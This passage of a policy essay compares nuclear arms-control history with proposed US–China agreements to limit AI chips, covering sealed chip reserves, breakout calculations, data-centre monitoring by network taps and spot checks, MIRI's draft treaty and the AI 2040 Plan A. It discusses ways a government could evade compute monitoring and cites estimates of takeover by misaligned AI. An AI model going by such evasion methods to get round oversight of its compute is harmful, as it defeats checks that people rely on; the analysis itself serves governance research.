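Ford, then a State Department official, explained the American position in a 2007 speech. The United States was dismantling some warheads but keeping others in case relations with other countries worsened or a type of missile or warhead developed a technical fault. The second reason had nothing to do with cheating; the country needed spares because it could no longer make new warheads in quantity. The George W. Bush and Obama administrations both planned to shrink the reserve once the country had modernised its warhead factories.

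Chip owners would reason the same way. A country that can count on new chips needs a sealed reserve less, so a cap on production would make governments want larger reserves.

### Uploading after New START

New START, the last of these treaties, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers but did not limit stored warheads. It expired in February 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that Russia offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline. After the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would still keep to the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

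The concern now is uploading, or putting stored warheads back on missiles and bombers. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60% by uploading. Russian crews could arm bombers within hours or days, but fully loading the submarines could take months, and changing the number of warheads on each land-based missile could take several years. The warning time therefore depends more on the delivery systems than on the warheads, much as the breakout time for stored chips depends on the data centres.

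Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally that they keep up to date, give these estimates for early 2026:

| Warheads | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| In reserve | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| Total | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Both countries have more warheads in reserve than deployed. Only 810 of Russia's reserve warheads are strategic, and the other 1,794 are for shorter-range weapons. Loading all 810 would enlarge Russia's deployed force by about 45%. A 2023 calculation gave a higher figure of 60%.

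Outsiders know least about the warheads that no treaty ever counted. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, report that the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's total, excluding retired warheads, at about 4,600 in March 2026, some 200 more than their own estimate. Both estimates include about 2,600 strategic warheads, so they differ only on short-range ones. Kristensen and Korda also note that New START's expiry ended the declarations from which the public could obtain official figures.

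Retired warheads are a step further from use, but they are still largely intact. Kristensen and colleagues think Russia dismantles 50 to 200 a year, so its present backlog would take 5 to 20 years to clear. Parts remain even after dismantling, and the United States has roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads in storage.

### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

Most of the world's governments have asked for more than this. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty review it about every five years. In 2000 they agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, the fifth of which was that the principle of irreversibility should apply to nuclear disarmament and arms reductions. In 2010 they committed to applying irreversibility, verifiability and transparency in carrying out their treaty obligations. None of the three reviews since then, the latest of which ended on 22 May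 2026, has produced a consensus document, according to NTI's *Three Strikes* (2026).

Neither text defines irreversibility. Disarmament cannot be literally irreversible, because a country that has built nuclear weapons will still know how to build them after destroying the last one. Later scholars have therefore mostly treated irreversibility as a matter of degree.

In a 1976 article, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether India had the bomb. He answered that the question calls for a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce and by what date, and he repeats this answer in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009). He compares the question to asking whether Switzerland had an army, since it did not really have one but could have one the next day if it decided to.

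Ford lists several things that "zero" nuclear weapons could mean. In the loosest sense, a few countries keep a handful of bombs as the core of a hedge. In a stricter sense, nobody has bombs but some countries keep the means to make them, which Ford notes would abandon the principle of irreversibility outright. In the strictest sense, nobody has bombs or wants them.

### The argument that the power to rearm deters cheating

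The case for deterring cheating by keeping the means to make nuclear weapons goes back to 1946, when the State Department's Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country it was in, so the report recommended spreading the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so no government would gain by going first. The report also recognised that other countries would not feel safe while all the plants were in the United States, because they could rely only on American good intentions or on secret plants of their own.

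During the Cold War, the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country with factories ready to expand could sign arms control treaties more safely, because it could make cheating unprofitable.

Jonathan Schell, an American writer who campaigned for disarmament, based his plan in *The Abolition* (1984) on the idea that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would deter cheating. Abolition had seemed to require a world government to punish cheats, which hardly any country wanted. Schell argued that the knowledge of how to build the bomb made such a government unnecessary. A cheat could use that knowledge to build an arsenal, but the countries it threatened could then build their own. The cheat would soon face the same balance of terror as before and would have gained nothing. In Schell's words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". The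 treaty would permit some preparations for making weapons and specify how advanced they could be.

The plan was also meant to reassure governments while they disarmed. The Peace Calendar noted in its 1984 review of the book that governments could turn back at any stage if the process broke down.

In *The Power of Abolition*, Schell later argued that if Russia broke an abolition treaty, no country could stop it, and the only response left would be to rearm. Sanctions or bombing might work against a small violator but would be useless or suicidal against a great power. The same is true of an AI agreement between the United States and China.

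By 2010 Schell was putting less weight on rearmament. In *Reaching Zero*, published in The Nation, Schell disclaims any elaborate plan for it and expects conventional forces to be enough to deal with a violator. He observes that all technical bans are reversible in principle, and hopes that law and moral revulsion would eventually make the ban on nuclear weapons as secure as the ban on slavery.

There is some evidence that potential weapons affect what governments do. Ford cites Japan, which could build a bomb if it chose to. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the American secretary of state hurried to Tokyo to confirm the alliance, and Japan's foreign minister then said the country was not considering nuclear weapons. This shows that an ally can use a potential bomb to get reassurance, but not that a potential bomb would deter an enemy.

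China is a closer comparison because it stores most of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their missiles, and other countries still treat it as a nuclear power. But China does not have to tell inspectors where the warheads are, whereas the parties to a chip agreement would know the address of every sealed warehouse.

### The argument that disarmed states would race

Schelling thought a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with a modest number of them. Every former nuclear power would assume that the others had plans to rearm in a crisis, and possibly hidden plutonium, since enough for a bomb would fit in a refrigerator's freezer. If war seemed likely, each government would start building weapons for fear that the others had already started.

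The first country to finish rebuilding would then have a few bombs while its rival was about to get some. It could use them on the rival's laboratories and factories, or threaten to do so unless the rival let inspectors in to dismantle its programme. Schelling also mentions an attack on the rival's leaders, followed by a demand for surrender. Its government could regard any of these as self-defence. Schelling therefore concludes that this would be "a nervous world", in which all the former nuclear powers would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and lists of one another's plants to attack.

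Schelling recognized that governments could deter nuclear rearmament by making it known that they would promptly rearm at any sign of it, as in Schell's plan. The two disagreed about what would happen if this threat failed, or if a government expected it to fail. Schell assumed that the second country to rearm would restore the balance, but Schelling feared that the first would not give it time to do so.

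The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that small arsenals are unstable because they are so sensitive to cheating. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when each side has 1,000, but they give their owner a monopoly when both sides are supposed to have none. As arsenals shrink, a government could gain more by cheating and has more to fear from a rival that might cheat. For the same reason, errors in counting AI chips matter more after deep cuts.

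Defenders of abolition reply that Schelling assumes governments would keep today's fears in a changed world. In a response published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Alex Bollfrass argues that great powers would give up nuclear weapons only after concluding that the weapons were of little use for defeating armies. They would also have set up a stronger system for enforcing the ban with conventional forces. He argues that they would therefore be less tempted to rearm in a crisis and less frightened if a rival did. Other critics doubt that a government could hide plutonium as the refrigerator example suggests, because it would not leave the plutonium unguarded, and inspectors could look for the guards and fences.

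Bollfrass's argument applies poorly to AI. A country might conclude that it could do without nuclear weapons, but AI chips make money and speed up research. A government that agreed to limits out of fear of the technology would still understand its value. Hidden chips may be easier to find than hidden nuclear weapons, though, because chips use a lot of electricity when running.

Some supporters of disarmament object to Schell's idea for a different reason. Harald Müller, whom Ford quotes, warns that a permanent capacity to rearm would need permanent institutions to maintain it, and that these institutions would have an interest in keeping that capacity from ever being abolished. With chips, companies that still owned the sealed stock and hoped to use it again would have a similar interest.

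### Five hidden units against a rival with none or with fifty

A simple calculation shows when a reserve of chips would deter cheating. Let one unit be 20,000 H100-equivalents, so the reference stock of one million is fifty units. Suppose a government has hidden five units, or 100,000 chips, which is well within the counting errors described earlier, and secretly starts the illustrative training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The run takes about 28.9 million chip-days, so the hidden chips would finish it in about 289 days.

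If the rival has destroyed its surplus and cannot get new chips, it has no chips to respond with, however early it discovers the breach. If it has 50 units in storage and needs 60 days to reinstall them, it can complete the same run 89 days after discovering the breach, so it will finish first if it discovers the breach before day 200. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming in each that the violator gets no new chips.

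| Rival's position | Days to complete the run after discovery | Latest discovery that lets it finish first |
|---|---|---|
| No stock, no new chips | Never | None |
| No stock, 100,000 new chips a month | 133 | Day 156 |
| 50 units stored, 60 days to reinstall | 89 | Day 200 |
| 50 units stored, 150 days to reinstall | 179 | Day 110 |

The second row is the case Schell described as "factory would deter factory". A rival with reliable suppliers could respond without a reserve, and would respond sooner than a rival whose reserve took 150 days to reinstall.

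A reserve works only against a small enough hidden stock. Let W be the size of the run in chip-days, h the number of hidden chips, R the number in reserve, D the days until discovery and a the days needed for reinstallation. The rival finishes first if

W/h > D + a + W/R.

If cheating is discovered after 30 days and reinstalling the reserve takes 60, a reserve of fifty units can beat a hidden stock of up to about twelve. Doubling the reserve to a hundred units raises that limit to fourteen, while keeping the reserve at fifty and halving the reinstallation time raises it to sixteen. A government that wants its reserve to deter cheating should therefore care more about how quickly it can reinstall the reserve than about the reserve's size. The other parties want reinstallation to be slow, because that protects them if the reserve's owner is the one cheating.

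Better algorithms would weaken the reserve's deterrent effect by leaving the rival less time to discover a breach. If the computing power needed for a given result falls threefold each year, five hidden units could finish the equivalent of the illustrative run in 96 days after one year, while the reserve would take 70. The rival would have to discover the breach within 27 days instead of 200. After two years, the hidden chips would need 32 days and the reserve 63, nearly all of it spent on reinstallation. The reserve would finish too late even if the rival discovered the breach on the first day. To preserve deterrence, the parties would have to shorten the reinstallation time every year or find hidden chips before anyone used them.

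The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker if the parties limited training because they feared losing control of the resulting model. In Schell's plan, a cheat gains nothing because the others can threaten it with the same weapons. Matching a training run likewise removes a cheat's advantage if it wanted a better model than anyone else's, but a second dangerous model would add to the danger of losing control. A cheat might therefore bet that a rival that signed out of this fear would not carry out its threat to match the run. A threat to destroy the cheat's running chips would avoid this problem, if the rival were able to carry it out.

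### When both sides have a reserve

Suppose instead that nobody has hidden anything, and two rival governments each have fifty sealed units that take 60 days to reinstall. One government breaks its seals and finishes its run on day 89. If inspectors at the warehouse raise the alarm at once and the other government takes a week to decide to do the same, it finishes on day 96. The first government's lead is the time the second took to notice and decide.

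One of the main disagreements about AI is whether a week's lead matters. If progress is gradual, a model that is a week ahead gives its owner very little advantage, so the two reserves would cancel out as Schell hoped. But Forethought worries that a single project could go from a first breakthrough to superintelligence within about a week, in which case the side that unsealed its reserve first would benefit.

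Fear that the other side will unseal first makes the problem worse, as Schelling predicted. In an example with invented values, each government assigns 3 to both reserves staying sealed, 10 to getting a usable lead, −20 to its rival getting one, and −5 to both unsealing with neither getting ahead. If the first to unseal has a 40% chance of getting a usable lead before the other can match it, unsealing first is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1 on average, and being second is worth −11.

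| Chance that going first gives a usable lead | Value of unsealing first | Value of being second | Expected chance of a rival's move above which it pays to go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −3.5 | −6.5 | 68% |
| 40% | 1 | −11 | 14% |
| 60% | 4 | −14 | Always pays |

In the bottom row, the reserves give governments a clear incentive to cheat. The danger in the middle row is less obvious. Neither government would break the agreement unprovoked, because 1 is less than 3. But if either came to believe there was a 15% chance that the other was about to unseal its reserve, it would do better to unseal first, and its preparations would then alarm the other. In the top row, where detection and response are fast, a government would have to think the other was more likely than not to unseal before it did so itself.

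The thresholds depend on these values. The situation in the middle row is dangerous because losing is much worse than winning is good, which is probably how both governments would see a race to superhuman AI.

### Access times, warning and the choice of sites

Unequal access times would be dangerous even if the reserves were the same size. A government that could reinstall fifty units in 14 days would finish the run on day 43, while a rival that needed 60 days would finish on day 89. The slower government would have to start 46 days earlier to finish at the same time, so it would be tempted to act on rumours that the faster one could ignore.

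The parties could set the rules so that both would need the same total time to reinstall their chips and complete a given run. Suppose the United States had one million chips in reserve and China had 400,000. The American stock would need 29 days for the illustrative run and the Chinese stock 72. If reinstallation took 60 days in the United States and 17 in China, both would finish on day 89. China's stores would have to be close to working data centres and America's further away. But these rules would balance the two sides for only one size of run. For a run ten times larger, the United States would need about 350 days and China about 740.

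Such a balance would also require the United States to give up most of its surplus. Under the equal cap of 3 million H100-equivalents described earlier, the US surplus would be more than 40 times China's. If the United States sealed its whole surplus, China would be in the position that the Acheson–Lilienthal report foresaw for countries without nuclear plants.

Schelling was especially critical of proposals to take warheads off their missiles and store them at a distance. American planners had spent two decades making their forces hard to destroy in a surprise attack, mainly by spreading them out. Separate storage would undo this, because an attacker could disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the road between them. Inspectors' reports would also make it impossible to keep the storage sites secret.

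An agreement could slow a violator down by keeping chips, network equipment and transformers at three separate sites, but this would make the reserve easier to disable, which is the weakness Schelling describes. If each site had an 80% chance of surviving an attack or sabotage, all three would survive only about half the time, and losing any one would make the reserve useless until its owner found replacements. Dividing the reserve equally among four sites, each with everything needed to run its share, would be much safer. On average 80% of the stock would survive, and the chance of losing all of it would be less than 1 in 600. The parties would have to choose between a reserve that is slow to misuse and one that is hard to destroy, and being hard to destroy matters more if they are relying on the reserve to deter cheating.

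They would also need to know quickly whether a rival had begun to unseal its chips. Schelling notes that strategists had two aims that are hard to combine. They wanted war preparations in a crisis to be discreet enough not to alarm the other side, but visible enough that the other side could tell when nobody was making them. Cameras and seals on chip containers would serve the second aim well, since an intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container.

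The difficulty would be false alarms. The reference stock would need about 5,000 seals, and if one in a thousand failed by accident each month, inspectors would find about five unexplained breaks a month. In quiet times, they could take their time recounting the chips in those containers. In a crisis, the other side might have to decide within days whether the breaks were accidental, so the parties would need inspectors already living near the warehouses and the right to open any container within hours.

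Schelling suggests one more safeguard, with little confidence that it would work. If disarmed states found themselves in a race to rearm, they might agree to rearm together to a small, equal level, under the inspections they had used for disarmament. A chip agreement could include a similar procedure. After a breach that inspectors could not explain, each side might unseal ten of its fifty units in front of the other's inspectors, then stop while the breach was investigated, so that neither had to choose between doing nothing and unsealing everything. But a government that wanted its chips back could get a fifth of them by arranging an unexplained breach, so the agreement would have to require both sides to reseal the chips by a fixed date, whatever the inspectors found.

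## Letting chips run approved work under monitoring

A reserve of chips deters cheating best when its owner can use it quickly, and chips that are already running are the quickest to use. Permitted use also preserves the owners' income and the public's AI services. In exchange, the other parties accept a short breakout time (29 days for the reference stock in the worked example) and rely on inspectors to notice when the chips switch to unapproved work.

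### What the chips could still do

Most of the approved work would probably be inference on existing models. The parties could keep a register of models trained before the agreement, and a data centre could run any registered model for customers. This would not completely stop AI from advancing, because developers can also use inference to improve models.

Scientific simulation, such as modelling the climate or the movement of molecules, uses the same chips but doesn't train an AI model. Small training runs could continue too. For instance, a hospital might train a model to read X-rays. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues explicitly protects specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

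Safety research is the hardest category to define, because researchers who study how models misbehave often have to train models themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes researchers deliberately creating misaligned models, which have goals their makers do not want, to observe them under tight control. Much of this work would fit under a limit on training size. But a developer could also present work on more capable models as safety research, so somebody would have to judge each request for an exception.

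### How inspectors could recognise forbidden training

The most developed approach combines declarations with spot checks. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper, proposes a version that engineers could add to existing data centres.

1. Inspectors fit network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable.
2. For each message, the tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone altered the message. Inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the messages.
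3. The owner declares which approved model produced each output, and from what input.
4. Inspectors pick some of the jobs at random. The owner hands over the messages for those jobs, and the hashes show whether they are the originals.
5. A computer with no connection to the outside world runs the jobs again. If the declared model does not produce the recorded output, the declaration was false.

Inspectors can rely on a few spot checks, as they can with stored chips. The owner of the reference stock could finish the illustrative training run in a year by secretly spending 7.9% of its chips' time on it. If the owner declared this work as chatbot traffic, about 7.9% of the declared jobs would be false, and re-running 37 jobs would again give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false job.

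Re-running a job confirms that the chips could have done what the owner declared, but it doesn't rule out other work. An owner might declare some chips idle but use them for training, so inspectors would also need other methods.

One way to keep chips to approved work is to limit the links between them. During ordinary training, racks of servers exchange updates to the model every few seconds, and these updates can be as large as the model itself. Inference mostly sends text, and by one rough estimate a rack needs only a few megabytes per second. If the parties limited each rack to 10 megabytes per second, it would take more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight.

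Developers can partly get around this limit by compressing the updates and sending them less often. With the compression that one team achieved when training a model with 72 billion weights, the limit would still slow training of the trillion-weight model about tenfold, so the reference stock would need about 290 days for the illustrative run instead of 29. That team used only 20 groups of chips, and nobody has shown that the method works with the thousands of groups in a leading data centre. Inspectors could make such training harder still by regularly wiping the racks' memory and reloading only approved models, which would erase any training progress the owner had not yet sent elsewhere.

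Power measurement is simpler but less precise. It would reveal whether a hall of supposedly idle chips was drawing full power, but it would reveal less about what busy chips were doing. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets a target of estimating computation from power use to within 10%. A 10% error across the reference stock would equal the work of 100,000 chips, which could finish the illustrative run in 289 days.

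### What engineers have shown to work by late 2026

Nobody has yet demonstrated such a system in a full data centre. The hardware project that is furthest along may be at Amodo, an engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building, which combines taps and re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200s, the H100's successor. *Fides*, an open-source software test version of such a tap, includes Amodo's own assessment of the remaining engineering tasks. Four were active, six had not started, seven were not on track, and the outlook for memory wiping was uncertain. In Amodo's first test, wiping a rack took about 24 hours and apparently missed more than 100 terabytes. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to under an hour.

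Some of the monitoring technology is closer to use. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. For the $35 billion site at New Carlisle, that would be under $3.5 million. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside a data centre is harder, and inspectors would probably have to phase it in.

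Re-running also needs software that gives exactly the same output every time, but AI software often produces tiny rounding differences between runs. The AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines already use reproducible software in large training runs, and Thinking Machines reports that it adds about 5% to the computing time. A treaty would require every program in the data centre to be reproducible, and a single update could break that reproducibility.

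Secrecy is the least settled problem. Owners would not want a rival government's computer to run their code and read their customers' questions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that would let auditors demand data later without either side having to trust a chip made by the other. Daniel Reuter and colleagues have suggested a test that would not require inspectors to read the code. The owner would have to show that a fixed model could reproduce each output from a small input and a small amount of computation. The limit on input would help distinguish answering questions from training, because a very long question to a chatbot takes about two megabytes, while training on a trillion words or word fragments takes about a million times as much data.

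Another possibility is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. In an experiment with tiny models, producing one took over a million times as long as the original computation. Spot checks may still be practical, because proving one output in a billion would take about 0.1% of a data centre's capacity. However, the computation needed rises steeply for long conversations.

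Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring equipment for existing data centres to be ready in one to two years, while Harack and colleagues thought that verifying rules about data-centre computation would take five years of serious effort. Confirming that a site runs only inference is easier than checking many kinds of training, which may explain part of the difference. Under either estimate, a government that wants to sign an agreement this winter would have to rely at first on people watching the sites, or switch off the chips it could not check.

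### The draft agreement from MIRI

Scher and colleagues designed their draft to address this problem. It would put chips in monitored storage if inspectors cannot check them. Its main rules concern the size of training runs. The times in the table are calculated for chips running at half their rated 8-bit speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
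| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running both models but could not train replacements on the same scale. The drafters chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms achieve more with the same number of FLOP. Monitored runs could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of banned research.

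Sixteen H100-equivalents is also the most that anyone could keep together outside a monitored site. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. The drafters accept that the rule would be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are difficult to find. The treaty's technical body could lower the limit to eight.

All larger clusters would have to be at declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could begin with data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and take another 30 days for those above 10,000. This schedule would suit the inspectors' limited capacity at the start, but would also give governments more time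 to hide smaller clusters.

MIRI's researchers believe that gathering today's chips at declared sites is the only feasible alternative to destroying them all. Another approach would be to build controls into the chips that could report or restrict their use wherever they were. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimated in 2024 that controls able to resist a government trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months. MIRI's researchers knew of no significant progress since and kept the two-to-five-year estimate. Aarne and colleagues estimated that producing new chips with the finished controls might then take another four years, but MIRI's researchers are optimistic that adding them to old chips could take one or two if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

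Gathering the chips also makes them easier to destroy. MIRI's researchers count this as an advantage because the other parties might have to destroy the chips of a government that persistently broke the treaty.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, has proposed relying on that threat much more heavily in its Plan A, the scheme that Forethought criticised for leaving so much "dry tinder" intact. Greenblatt, who proposed the matched cuts described earlier, is one of the plan's six authors. *AI 2040*, which the group published in July 2026, presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

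*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the deal that the two governments make in 2029 in the story. First, companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for the chips of every company holding more than 0.001% of the world's computing capacity, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. These figures imply a world stock of 280 million, about five times the estimate for the end of 2026. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Data centres keep running existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to confirm that they do nothing else.

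Each government ends the year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing capacity. One per cent of the world stock would still be 2.8 million chips, enough for the illustrative training run in about ten days. The AI Futures Project can tolerate this because it worries less about a single run than about a long research programme in which AI improves AI. Its *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that such a programme would go about six times slower with a tenth of the computing power, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same rule applies to the next factor of ten, a secret project with 1% of the chips would be about 36 times slower than one that used them all. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed to the scenario, reports that the team expects a secret project to need more than a decade.

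Training resumes in 2030, with almost all research made public. Companies keep building data centres, and by 2034 the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents. In theory, these could perform all the operations of the illustrative run in 42 seconds. Monitoring alone would give no useful warning of a breach, so by then the two countries also rely on an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction.

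In a scenario Forethought describes, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China's forces, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the rival government to keep running. If China discovered an American breach, it would stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres in Mongolia. The United States could do the same to China's data centres in Canada.

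The authors are far from sure that this would last. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they put the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the risk were the same every year, the deal would have about a 28% chance of failing within five years, when the world would have more than 200 times as many chips as at the start. The AI Futures Project lists how often such agreements decay among the questions that need more work.

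The authors recommend the plan anyway because they think the alternatives are worse. Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan A and a 25% chance under a continued race. Five of the six put the chance that governments will adopt anything like Plan A between 3% and 15%.

### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

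In nuclear deterrence, a government does not attack because its rival would strike back. Forethought points out that the same logic works against Plan A. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would then expect to lose its own. China would lose less in the short term by leaving the American chips alone and joining the race. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which make up much of the economy by the 2030s in the story. A government would have to fear misaligned AI a great deal to accept that loss, and its successor might fear it less.

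Under Plan A, each country also keeps some chips in a sealed reserve, called cold storage, in proportion to how many it had before the deal. This makes the threat even less equal. The two sets of shares below are Forethought's.

| Holder | Share of running chips in 2040 | Share of chips in cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 45% | 12% |

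If the two countries destroyed each other's running chips, the United States would go from having less than twice as much computing power as China to having ten times as much. China would therefore have a strong reason not to carry out its threat, and the United States would know this.

Forethought suggests taking the decision away from politicians by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked it.

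Friedman also worries about false alarms. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side has weapons, such as those on submarines, that would survive an attack. But Plan A's data centres are valuable and deliberately easy to destroy, so a government that expected to lose its own might seize or attack its rival's first. This is Schelling's objection to storing warheads away from their missiles, applied to chips that are in daily use. Friedman also objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient pieces of land, when both have governments that might refuse.

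### Disputes, alarms and unequal losses

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A has detailed rules for destroying chips but almost none for settling disagreements. In the story, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both agree to ban it. The critic doubts that any government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come between a complaint and a missile strike. Giving other countries a tie-breaking vote might solve this, but neither Washington nor Beijing would want to be outvoted.

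One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt any better procedure someone proposed. Even without one, the author argued, public research and mutual vulnerability would be a clear improvement on the present race. That may be true, but it does not explain why the two governments would sign. They could borrow from older treaties by requiring a fixed period of inspection and talks before anyone destroyed anything, but a period long enough for talks might also give a cheating government time to finish what it was doing.

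The same critic argues that the start of a dangerous advance in AI would be harder to identify than a missile launch, which each side knows the other can detect by radar. Governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree, so each might suspect that the other would use the threat for unrelated reasons. Plan A's openness partly addresses this, because researchers everywhere could debate a risky method before anyone used it on a large scale. A simple rule would help more. If all new training is banned, as in the first year of Plan A, or the limit is a number, as in MIRI's draft, inspectors can establish a breach without agreeing on how dangerous it is.

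If China's economy depended less on AI chips than the US economy did, Beijing might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' stocks, since China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. The United States, with its larger reserve, would end up further ahead in computing power. Which country gained overall would depend on how much of each economy ran on AI by then, which neither government could be sure of when it signed.

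Séb Krier, who once worked on AI for the British government, likewise expects such asymmetries to push countries into a more dangerous race between states. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that a race would be easier to manage once the deal was in place, because the countries would already have the means to slow down together. But this would be true only while the deal lasted, and Forethought's figures suggest that a race after its collapse would be much faster than one today.

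### Who else could read the traffic

Equipment that lets inspectors check what a chip is doing could also let a government read what people ask their AI models. If people use their phones mainly to reach models in data centres, this risk would remain even if the rules left phones and laptops alone, as Astral Codex Ten argues they would. The critic of Plan A expects businesses, engineers and political campaigns to do most of their thinking with AI, and compares this monitoring to giving the government access to every file on every computer.

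AI companies can protect their users by not storing questions and answers, which is called zero data retention. According to the critique, Plan A would limit full zero data retention to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could offer it with occasional checks, and up to 100 billion would have no such protection. At those limits, about one in a million H100-equivalents would offer full privacy. Plan A would also ban the release of new advanced models that people could download and run on their own machines.

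The author who replied was willing to drop the ban on downloadable models and allow much more private use, and wrote that Plan A would still work fairly well with those changes. The critic's deeper worry is that a government could accept the monitoring and later drop the privacy rules, since no other country would punish it for spying on its own citizens. The author agreed but thought every other likely path had the same weakness.

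Krier similarly objects that the taps would detect cheating on the deal but not prevent abuse by the state. The authors answer that the American government can already look inside data centres. They think the taps would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see the code that trains the most important models. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

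Open training code would probably make it harder for a company or government to build a secret agenda into a model. But it would not protect the model's users from surveillance. An American official who wants to read someone's conversations now generally has to demand the records from a company, which can object. Monitoring equipment already fitted to the cables could let the official read them without going through the company.

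Scher and colleagues face the same objection to their own draft. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several governments at once.

The design of the equipment would matter as much as the law. If the taps recorded only hashes and the owner kept the messages, inspectors would see the contents of a conversation only when they picked it for a spot check. If zero-knowledge proofs came to require little enough computation, inspectors could avoid reading even those conversations. The parties could also set aside some chips for private use and limit their network connections so tightly that the chips could not take part in large-scale training. Inspectors would then have much less reason to read the traffic from those chips.

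## How inference can raise AI capability

The case for permitted use rests on the assumption that inference is safe because it leaves a model's weights unchanged, and that a model nobody retrains therefore stays as capable as it was when the agreement began. Existing law rests on a similar assumption. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and that neither this threshold nor the one in a revoked American order accounts for inference.

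What people can achieve with a model depends partly on how much computation they use to run it and what they do with the outputs. They can use more computation on each problem, train another model on the outputs, generate trial answers for reinforcement learning, or have AI agents work on AI research.

### More computation for each problem

More computation during inference can raise a model's capability without further training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with more computation it can try more approaches and check them. Its operator can also run the model on the same problem many times and keep the best answer, or divide the work among many copies.

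Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates how much this is worth. Spending ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as three to ten times more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Ord's rule of thumb, in powers of ten, is

effective pretraining = actual pretraining + 0.7 × increase in inference.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 powers of ten to its effective training compute. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train Grok 4.

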